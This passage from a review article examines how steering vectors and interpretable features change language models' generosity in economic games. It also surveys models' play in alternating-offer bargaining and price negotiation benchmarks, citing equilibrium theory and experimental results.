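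To learn what these features do, the researchers ran the model on 180 questions from standard tests. Half call for quick association, such as judging whether a film review is positive, and half for several steps of reasoning, such as school maths problems. If a feature was active on q of the quick questions and r of the reasoning questions, its score is

(r − q) / (r + q).

A feature active on 30 reasoning questions and 10 quick ones scores 0.5. The 328 features with the highest scores were labeled "System 2" and the 327 with the lowest "System 1", after psychologists' terms for slow and fast thinking, and the other 1,393 were left unlabeled.

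### Replacing one group of features at a time

So far the features are only associated with generosity, and activation patching tests whether they cause it. The researchers run the model on the generous prompt again, but replace the activations of the chosen features with their values from the selfish prompt. A feature with an activation of 3 under the generous prompt and 0.5 under the selfish one would be set to 0.5. The prompt still contains the word "generous", and the rest of the computation runs as usual.

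Replacing the System 2 features cut the average gift by 10.3 percentage points. Replacing the System 1 features cut it by 1.0 point, and replacing an equally large random set of unlabelled features cut it by 0.6. The two characters' gifts differ by 27 points, so the System 2 features alone account for almost two-fifths of the gap. Inserting the generous values under the selfish prompt raised gifts in a similar pattern.

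Zhang and colleagues suggest that fairness in the model may depend more on deliberate processing than on automatic responses. The feature labels are weak evidence for this. School maths problems are full of numbers and have numerical answers, unlike most film reviews and stereotypes, so a "System 2" feature may just deal with quantities. Two of the three published examples promote "0" and "50", which fits this explanation. The System 2 features also tend to lie in later layers than the System 1 features, closer to the answer, where a change might have more effect whatever the feature represents. The model wrote no reasoning before giving its number, and when Li and Shirado compared models with and without written reasoning, reasoning lowered the gifts in every model family.

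Sorting the features by the words they promote gives a result that depends less on these labels. Replacing features that promote words about the split, such as "zero", "minimal" or "equal", changed the gifts substantially, while replacing those that promote emotional words, such as "sad" or "exciting", hardly changed them. In this model, the word "selfish" seems to affect the gifts mainly by changing which amounts are likely.

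### One vector in several games

Activation patching needs a second prompt to copy values from. To do without one, the researchers combined the differences in the 655 labelled features into a steering vector, a list of numbers that points from selfish activity to generous activity. They then gave the model the neutral prompt and added the vector to its activity as it answered:

h′ = h + c × v,

where v is the vector and c sets the strength. A positive c moves the activity in the generous direction and a negative c in the selfish direction. Gifts moved steadily with c, towards an even split at one end and towards nothing at the other.

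The researchers then applied the same vector, without adjusting it, to games they had not used to make it. As proposer in the ultimatum game, the model offered more with c = 1 and less with c = −1. As responder, it set a higher minimum acceptable offer with c = 1 and a lower one with c = −1. Zhang and colleagues plot these shifts as curves and give no averages. In the trust game, for which they do give averages, the model sent 16.4 per cent of its money with no steering, 43.2 per cent with c = 1 and 2.8 per cent with c = −1. Contributions to a public goods game also rose and fell with c.

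The "generous" vector made the model demand more as a responder. A responder who simply cared more about the other player would accept more offers, because each refusal also costs the proposer money. In the fairness formula, the vector raised both guilt, which makes a dictator give, and envy, which makes a responder refuse. It therefore seems closer to a preference for equal shares than to kindness.

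The dictator-game vector's effect on refusals is some evidence against the idea that the model only repeats a memorised answer for each game. If the model had stored one number for dictators and another for responders, a vector taken from the dictator game would have no obvious effect on refusals. But the vector could also work by pulling any answer towards half of the range, which is a common answer in all of these games. The public goods game allowed contributions of up to 20 dollars, so the vector does more than make the number 50 likelier, but it could still be pulling contributions towards 10 dollars.

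Zhang and colleagues' version of the dictator game in which the recipient gets only a quarter of each dollar the dictator gives up could separate the two explanations. The dictator must give up 80 of the 100 dollars to make the payoffs equal, at 20 each. A stronger taste for equality should move gifts towards 80, whereas a pull towards half should move them towards 50. The researchers report only that gifts rose.

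Their placebo test doesn't distinguish between the explanations either. They applied the vector to three reasoning puzzles with numerical answers, including the bat-and-ball problem, and the answers hardly changed. This shows that the vector doesn't disturb every numerical reply. But a puzzle has one correct answer, and the model may favor it too strongly for the vector to change it, while a dictator can reasonably give any amount. A better control is a choice with no correct answer and no second player, such as how much of 100 dollars to put into a risky investment. The researchers ran this task too, but their results section doesn't describe the outcome.

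### Setting a responder's threshold

*Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* steers a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, as a responder to offers of a share of 100 tokens. The table shows the approximate offer at which the forty agents in each condition began to accept.

| Change to the model or prompt | Offer at which agents began to accept |
|---|---|
| None | 30 |
| Persona prompt describing an altruistic character | 10 |
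| Six worked examples in the prompt, all refusing | 40 |
| Six worked examples in the prompt, all accepting | 10 |
| Steering with a probe, at various strengths | 30 to 60 |

A probe is a simple classifier that learns to tell two kinds of internal activity apart. To train this one, the researchers recorded the model's activity in many trials and labelled each trial by whether the model accepted or refused the offer. The probe gives every number in the activity a weight, and these weights form the steering vector. The researchers chose a target threshold, such as 45, and searched for the steering strength that produced it.

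They call the vector "altruism" because they count accepting an offer as altruistic. That label is doubtful for a responder, since a player who cares only about money also accepts every offer. In Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, the generous direction made the responder demand more. Two papers can therefore both report steering a model towards altruism while changing the responder's behaviour in opposite ways.

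The probe may also have learned something simpler. Models accept large offers and refuse small ones, so a vector that separates accepted from refused trials could represent the size of the offer or just the word "Accept". The threshold of 60 also suggests this, because no value of the envy weight would make a responder refuse half the pie but accept 60. A probe that can set any threshold from 30 to 60 is useful for controlling a simulated player, but it gives little evidence about the model's own view of a fair share.

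The researchers also raised the activation of a single sparse autoencoder feature, which its makers had labelled "Altruistic and selfless behavior or intentions". Without steering, the features most active during the game concerned economic trade-offs, cooperation versus competition in game theory, and the language of offers and counter-offers. The altruism feature was not among the top ten, but became the most active once they raised it. A feature that changes behaviour when raised may not have influenced that behaviour before.

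Steering's advantage over prompting was also smaller here than in a gambling task. Changing how many of the six worked examples showed an accepted offer moved the threshold gradually from 40 to 10, much as a steering vector would.

### A vector made from moral dilemmas

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, made their vector from 50 everyday moral dilemmas about things like charity and helping a colleague, whereas both vectors above came from economic games. They had Qwen2.5-7B answer each dilemma under five instructions to be altruistic and five to be self-interested. The vector is the difference in the model's average activity between the two sets of answers. They added it at layer 20 of 28 while the model played.

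As a dictator, Qwen2.5-7B gave 15 dollars of 100 with no steering and 55 at a steering strength of 3. Its ultimatum offers also rose. The dilemmas were not about dividing a pie, so a preference for the number 50 is a less likely explanation here than in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. This result is therefore better evidence that a model's giving in these games draws on something it also uses in other situations.

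Steering in the opposite direction had little effect. Gifts fell slightly as the strength went down to −2, then rose again at stronger negative settings. Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may not be opposite ends of one line inside the model. A simpler explanation for the weak effect is that Qwen2.5-7B started at only 15 dollars, so its gifts had little room to fall, while Llama 3.1 8B started at 46 dollars and could drop much further. Gifts probably rose again because the steering had begun to break the model. At extreme strengths in either direction, Qwen's stated reasons no longer matched its choices, and it sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

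Steering also changed what the model wrote more than what it gave. In one game, the model had caused the other player to lose $100 and could pay some of it back. GPT-4.1 mini rated the model's answers for altruism. Between no steering and the strongest setting, the ratings tripled, while the payments rose by only 50%.

Sun and Zhang made a separate vector for how generous the model expects other players to be. It changed the model's predictions about others more than the altruism vector did. In the ultimatum game, a proposer's offer depends on both its sense of fairness and whether it expects a refusal. Steering with each vector on its own could show how much each factor contributes to the offer, but Sun and Zhang did not try this.

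### Vectors for age, gender and a later meeting

Ma (2025), in *Computational Basis of LLM's Decision Making in Social Simulation*, looked for the effect of single details in the dictator game, again in Llama 3.1 8B. In 1,000 games, a program randomly drew the dictator's gender and age, whether the dictator could also take money, and whether the players would meet later. To get a vector for gender, Ma subtracted the average activity for one gender from the average for the other, then removed whatever overlapped with the vectors for the other details. If u is the gender vector and w the age vector, what remains of u is

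u − (u·w / w·w) w.

Another vector pointed from games in which the model gave nothing to games in which it gave half. Ma added only the part of the gender vector that lay along this giving vector, and did the same for the other details. According to the abstract, such changes can substantially alter how a detail relates to the gift.

The last step limits what the experiment can show about gender or age. The part of any vector that lies along the giving vector is a multiple of the giving vector, so at a given layer the changes for gender, age and a later meeting differ only in strength and sign. Such a change would affect gifts whatever its label. The experiment does add evidence that Llama 3.1 8B has a direction for giving half rather than nothing.

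### Steering and the model's own disposition

Zhang and colleagues found their direction by telling the model to play a generous or a selfish character, so adding the vector may do what the persona prompt does. If so, the transfer between games shows that the model plays a selfish character consistently, but its default giving could have other causes. Negative steering lowered gifts under the neutral prompt, which shows that the direction can change the default, but not that the default depends on it. A direct test would be to set the 655 features to zero under the neutral prompt and see whether the model still gives 46 per cent.

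Sun and Zhang also measured Qwen2.5-7B's activity along their altruism vector without altering that activity. With no instruction or persona in the prompt, it was about as low as when they told the model to be self-interested. This fits the small amount the model gives by default.

These experiments also cover few models. Zhang and colleagues tested a single model with 8 billion parameters, and chose its features from nine pairs of prompts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses 250 samples for each vector, a number chosen by checking how many samples the vectors needed to stabilize. Cook and colleagues tested a somewhat broader set of open models, most with between 7 and 27 billion parameters. Steering vectors reliably led these models to keep more in dictator-style games, while personas of invented Americans, with an age, a job and a home town,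 had less effect. Steering was less reliable in a job-search task, where offers arrive one at a time and the model has to decide when to stop searching.

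## Bargaining over several rounds

A refusal in the ultimatum game leaves both players with nothing, but in most real bargaining it leads to a counter-offer and the players lose only time. Economists model this with alternating offers, and since 2024 researchers have had language models play such games, ranging from splitting a sum of money to agreeing on a supply contract.

### A pie that shrinks with every refusal

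Two players divide 100 points. The first player proposes a split. If the second player refuses, he makes the next proposal, and they take turns until one accepts. A player's discount factor is the fraction of a point's value that remains when the point arrives one round later. To a player with a discount factor of 0.9, 10 points in the next round are worth 9 points now.

Ariel Rubinstein solved the version without a last round in 1982. Let d1 and d2 be the discount factors of the first and second player, a the share that the first player gets whenever she proposes, and b the share that the second player gets whenever he proposes. If he refuses her offer, he gets b one round later, which is worth d2 × b to him now. She offers exactly that and keeps

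a = 1 − d2 × b.

The same reasoning applies to his proposals, so b = 1 − d1 × a. Putting this into the first equation gives

a = (1 − d2) / (1 − d1 × d2).

If both discount factors are 0.9, the first player gets 0.1/0.19, or about 53 per cent. If hers is 0.9 and the second player's is 0.8, she gets 0.2/0.28, or about 71 per cent, because each round of delay reduces the value of his share by 20 per cent and hers by only 10 per cent. If the less patient player goes first instead, he gets about 36 per cent. Under Rubinstein's theorem, which *Information Bargaining* (2025) restates, the players agree in the first round, so they lose nothing to delay.

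A known last round changes the equilibrium split because that round is an ultimatum game. With two rounds and discount factors of 0.9, the second player could take the whole pie in round two, so the first player must offer 90 per cent of it in round one. With twelve rounds, the first player gets about 38 per cent.

Near-even offers are weaker evidence of fairness in bargaining over several rounds than in the ultimatum game. When the game has no last round, a purely selfish player with a discount factor of 0.9 offers an equally patient opponent 47 of 100 points. In a one-round game, that player offers 1 point or nothing.

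### The GLEE benchmark

*GLEE* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024) is the first large benchmark of this kind, with free-text messages as well as numbers. In its three families of games, players bargain over a sum of money by alternating offers, negotiate the price of a product, or try to persuade a buyer. The 13 models tested, which include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, are now old. They played about 33,700 bargaining games over sums of $100, $10,000 and $1,000,000, with discount factors between 0.8 and 1. Half of the set-ups had a known limit of twelve rounds, and in the other half the players did not know when the game would end.

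The researchers also had 3,405 people play against the models. They adjusted all earnings for the settings and expressed them relative to Gemini 1.5 Flash. As first players in the bargaining game, people earned 6.6 points more than Gemini, while the best models earned 1.4 points more. As second players, people earned 17.1 points less than Gemini, while every model came within 3 points of it.

Shapira and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to judge later offers against the first one. The correlation between the opener's first offer and final payoff was 0.63 when a model opened against a person and 0.18 when a person opened against a model. But the correlation also depends on how often the responder accepts the first offer, because that offer then determines the payoff. People who accepted a poor first offer just to finish the game would produce the same correlation without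 any anchoring.

People earned less than every model in the price negotiations, both as sellers and as buyers. Their mild opening offers may be part of the reason. In a price game in *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), any price between 225,000 and 235,000 dollars was acceptable to both sides. Small OpenAI models playing the buyer opened at 225,000, which would give the buyer the whole gain, while people opened near the middle of the range.

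No model did best against every opponent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the strongest second player on average. Mistral Large earned the most against it as first player, despite ranking eleventh of the 13 models in that role overall.

### An agent with a minimum offer for people and another for machines

GLEE later became the basis of a competition in which entrants' agents played against people, other agents and the organisers' own programs. *Beating the Pool, Not the Game* (Srivastava and Aqlan, 2026) describes an entry that follows fixed rules and sends template messages, using no language model while it plays.

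The competition scores each game by comparing the payoff with what earlier players earned in the same role and settings. The agent calculates its equilibrium share by working backwards if the last round is known, and by Rubinstein's formula otherwise. It then moves its demand towards what other players have earned. Early in a game it aims for a payoff that only a tenth of them exceeded, and later it settles for less. Its rules keep most of its demands between 52 and 80 per cent of the pot.

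The agent never offers less than 37 per cent of the pot to an opponent it knows to be human, 26 per cent to a known AI agent, or 32 per cent when it doesn't know which it faces. Srivastava and Aqlan set these floors by hand. They say the floors follow "ultimatum evidence" and cite the finding that people reject lopsided splits at a cost to themselves, but they do not derive the numbers. The 37 per cent equals the average offer in the 1982 ultimatum experiment they cite, though they do not connect the two.

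The researchers tested the floors afterwards by replaying logged games with different values. Raising all three by a fifth improved the agent's average score by less than half a percentile point, and lowering them by a fifth reduced it by about a quarter of a point. The improvement came from games in which a statistical model had to guess the opponents' replies. In games where every reply could be taken from the logs, higher floors made the score slightly worse. The floor for people had little chance to affect the score, because on the days for which the researchers give a breakdown, about half of the opponents were known agents and the rest did not reveal what they were.

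### What the opponents would accept

The agent's logs are better evidence about thresholds than its floors are. For each game, Srivastava and Aqlan noted the largest share that the opponent refused and the smallest that it accepted. Of the 19,454 opponents that both refused and accepted offers, 93 per cent behaved as if they had one fixed threshold for the whole game. Each game had only a few offers, so an opponent could easily fit this pattern by chance.

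The researchers then estimated how the threshold depends on the opponent's patience. When the AI agent was known to be an AI and had a discount factor of 0.95, the opponent's median threshold was 28 to 32 per cent of the pot if the opponent's own discount factor was 0.8, and 51 to 56 per cent if it was 1. Rubinstein's formula for a game without a last round gives 17 and 100 per cent. The opponents' thresholds therefore rose with their patience, but by much less than those of purely selfish players would, and were closer to half.

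These thresholds lie above the 26 per cent floor. On the fitted curves, about four in ten of the impatient agents would accept an offer of 26 per cent, and almost none of the patient ones would. The floor reflects how little its designers thought a machine might accept and is not a measured threshold. The estimates can't be attributed to any named model, because entrants combined models with prompts and code, and some used no model at all.

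In games where neither side knew the other's discount factor or the number of rounds, opponents accepted 83 per cent of opening offers of exactly half the pot and only 61 per cent of those offering 48 per cent. This gap suggests that many agents applied a rule such as "accept half". Even so, the version of the agent that always opened with an even split, and accepted modest offers early on, scored about 2.4 percentile points lower than the standard version. It closed more deals in the first round, but on worse terms.

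The agent played 117,280 games, and its account finished 26th of 71. That rank came from one of three copies that ended the season on the same rules. The original and its copies had bargaining ratings ranging from 1987 to 2231, so much of the difference between entrants may be luck or the order in which they met opponents.

The replays are more informative than the ranking. In games where the logs determined every reply, an agent that followed the equilibrium alone scored roughly 5 to 8 percentile points lower than the final version. An agent that proposed and accepted only even splits did about as badly. The researchers caution that their replays may exaggerate effects, since a change they had also tested in live play lowered the score about twice as much in the replay.

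### Training a model to trade

All of these agents bargained over a pot whose size both sides knew. In a sale, each side usually knows only its own limit. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) give the buyer a secret maximum price and the seller a secret minimum price. If the seller's limit is 60 dollars and the buyer's is 100, a deal creates a gain of 40 dollars, and at a price of 70 dollars the seller gets a quarter of it. In about a third of the scenarios, the seller's limit is above the buyer's, so they should not make a deal.

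The first experiment consisted of 15,000 negotiations among five models, all with advice on tactics in their prompts. When selling, the other models opened at about twice their own limits, while OpenAI's o3 opened at about three times its limit and then conceded quickly. It won 77 per cent of the gain as a seller and still closed 96 per cent of the possible deals. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accommodating buyer, and won the smallest share (24 per cent) and closed the fewest deals (86 per cent).

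The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B in two stages. In the first, the models learned to imitate negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had conducted with itself. In the second, reinforcement learning, they bargained against GPT-4.1 and received a score for each negotiation. A model tried each scenario eight times, and the training made its behaviour in the better-scoring attempts more likely. The score was

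R = 0.5 × P + 0.5 × E + 0.5 × C + S,

where P and E measure whether the model's commands were readable and ran correctly, C measures whether it avoided terms worse than ones already refused, and S is its share of the gain, or zero without a deal.

The table gives results against GPT-4.1. The last row covers scenarios in which no profitable deal for both sides existed.

| Model, role and measure | Original | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
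|---|---|---|---|
| 8B as buyer, share of the gain | 22% | 41% | 20% |
| 14B as seller, share of the gain | 39% | 51 to 68%, depending on the item's price | 40% |
| 14B as seller, possible deals closed | 97% | 49% | 99% |
| 8B as seller, loss-making deals accepted | 4.0% | 0.5% | 4.0% |

Imitation taught the models to hold out for better terms. This helped the 8B buyer, which also closed more deals, but the 14B seller held out too much and lost deals. The seller originally won about 38 per cent of the available gain on average, counting failed deals as zero. After imitation it won between 25 and 34 per cent. Reinforcement learning recovered the lost deals and raised its share to 40 per cent, but most of this improvement only made up for the loss from imitation.

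Bergemann and colleagues blame the score, because its S part is zero both when a model sensibly walks away and when it accepts a losing price, so the training doesn't discourage bad deals. This explains why the 8B seller went back to accepting losing prices, and the 14B seller's return to quick agreement did raise its expected score. It doesn't explain why the 8B buyer's share of the gain fell by half. The published deal rates for that buyer are inconsistent, but none is high enough to offset the fall, so its average S must have dropped even though the training rewarded S. The other three parts of the score can add up to 1.5 points, against at most 1 for S, and may have had more influence on the training.

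The gains from imitation also appeared against o3-mini, which the models had not been trained against. The 8B seller's share against it rose from 25 to 65 per cent. So the model had learned a way of bargaining that worked against more than one opponent, and the second stage removed it.

### Delay in supply-chain contracts

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* reports 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max. A seller makes a product for 30 dollars a unit, and a buyer resells it for 60. The buyer knows whether to expect demand of about 80 units or about 40, while the seller considers both equally likely. They have up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a payment, and the prompt gives both players' discount factors to each of them.

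In the main experiment, where each model bargained with a copy of itself, 98.9 per cent of negotiations ended in agreement. They took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium. Before discounting, the contracts achieved 95 per cent of the maximum joint profit. After discounting, they achieved 66 per cent, compared with 96 per cent in equilibrium. A round between two models takes seconds, so this loss is real only if the discount factors in the prompt match some actual loss from waiting, such as waiting for human approval between rounds. The researchers treat the discounting as a stress test.

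The strongest models took longer than the weakest (3.25 rounds against 2.75) and reached better contracts before discounting was applied. When the researchers removed the discount factors from the prompt, the average length rose from 3.4 to 4.0 rounds. The models therefore responded to the discounting, but much too weakly to settle as quickly as they should in theory.

The models' splits of the profit also changed with patience, but less than they would in equilibrium. When the buyer's discount factor was 0.4 and the seller's was 0.9, the buyer would get 13 per cent of the profit in equilibrium, but buyers played by the models got 40 per cent. With the two factors reversed, the buyer would get 91 per cent in equilibrium, but the models' buyers got 71 per cent. The four factors the researchers analysed (patience, the buyer's demand, the model's tier and who opened) together explain only 15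 per cent of the variation in the split, and patience accounts for 90 per cent of that explained variation.

When only the buyer knows its demand, a buyer with high demand has a reason to pose as one with low demand, because the seller would then ask for less. From the models' written reasoning, the researchers estimated that high-demand buyers did this in 14 per cent of their turns on average, while low-demand buyers posed as high-demand buyers in 1 per cent. Low-demand buyers more often tried to prove that their demand was low. But high-demand buyers posed least when they were impatient, when in theory they should pose most. Sellers who made the first offer usually asked for about 60 units, the average of the two demand levels. In equilibrium, they would make an offer that the two types of buyer would answer differently.

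The results also varied by developer. With copies of the same model on both sides, buyers won 40 per cent of the profit on average with OpenAI's models, 50 with Google's and 70 with Alibaba's. This could mean that Alibaba's models bargain hard as buyers or that they concede too much as sellers. Matches between different developers' models suggest the second, because Qwen3-Max kept only 27 per cent of the profit when it sold to GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro.

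### Does one-shot play predict play over several rounds?

No study appears to have compared how the same models bargain in one-shot and multi-round games. The closest is *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, in which Affonso had 25 models each play the ultimatum game, the Nash demand game and a five-round alternating-offers game. However, the ultimatum game was probably not one-shot, and the main text doesn't report each model's results for alternating offers. The data are public, so anyone could calculate the correlation between models' results across the games.

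Comparing a few models across separate experiments gives some hints about how extra rounds affect the split. GPT-5 mini offered about 7 per cent in Araujo and Uhlig's ultimatum game and would accept almost anything, so a proposer playing against a copy would keep more than nine-tenths of the pie. In the supply-chain game, with copies of GPT-5 mini on both sides, the buyer got 42 per cent of the profit. Selfish play could explain both results, because a selfish player who reasons backwards would offer very little in a single round and far more when the opponent can make a counter-offer.

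Llama 3.3 70B is harder to explain this way. It gave away nearly the whole pie when it played for itself in the one-shot game, but in GLEE it tied for best of the 13 models at making the first proposal. It could not have earned that much in GLEE by giving away nine-tenths of the pie. The most likely reason for the difference is the ambiguous wording of the one-shot prompt, but the two results are a reason to be cautious about calling this model generous.

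The competition logs allow a better-controlled comparison. In price negotiations where both sides knew each other's limits, Srivastava and Aqlan's agent sometimes saved its toughest demand for its final counter-offer, which left the opponent about 1 per cent of the gain. Opponents accepted 670 of 738 such offers, as a selfish responder would in the ultimatum game. In the alternating-offers game, however, opponents in the same competition usually held out for a quarter to a half of the pot. Responders that hold out for more over several rounds can therefore still accept very little at the end.

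Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested how well base models and their post-trained versions predict whether people accept an offer in GLEE's bargaining game. The base model did better in 75 of 79 pairs. But post-trained models did better in the first round of GLEE's games, before the players had any history, and in one-shot games presented as payoff tables. The researchers suggest that post-training teaches models what people approve of, which predicts simple choices well, while later choices depend more on retaliation and on what the other player has already done.

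A direct test could use the last round of a game with a known length, because that round is an ultimatum game with a history. A researcher would first measure a model's acceptance function in the one-shot game, then make the same offers in the last round, after either friendly or greedy earlier offers. If the last-round function matched the one-shot function after both kinds of history, the one-shot threshold would be useful to know before letting the model negotiate.
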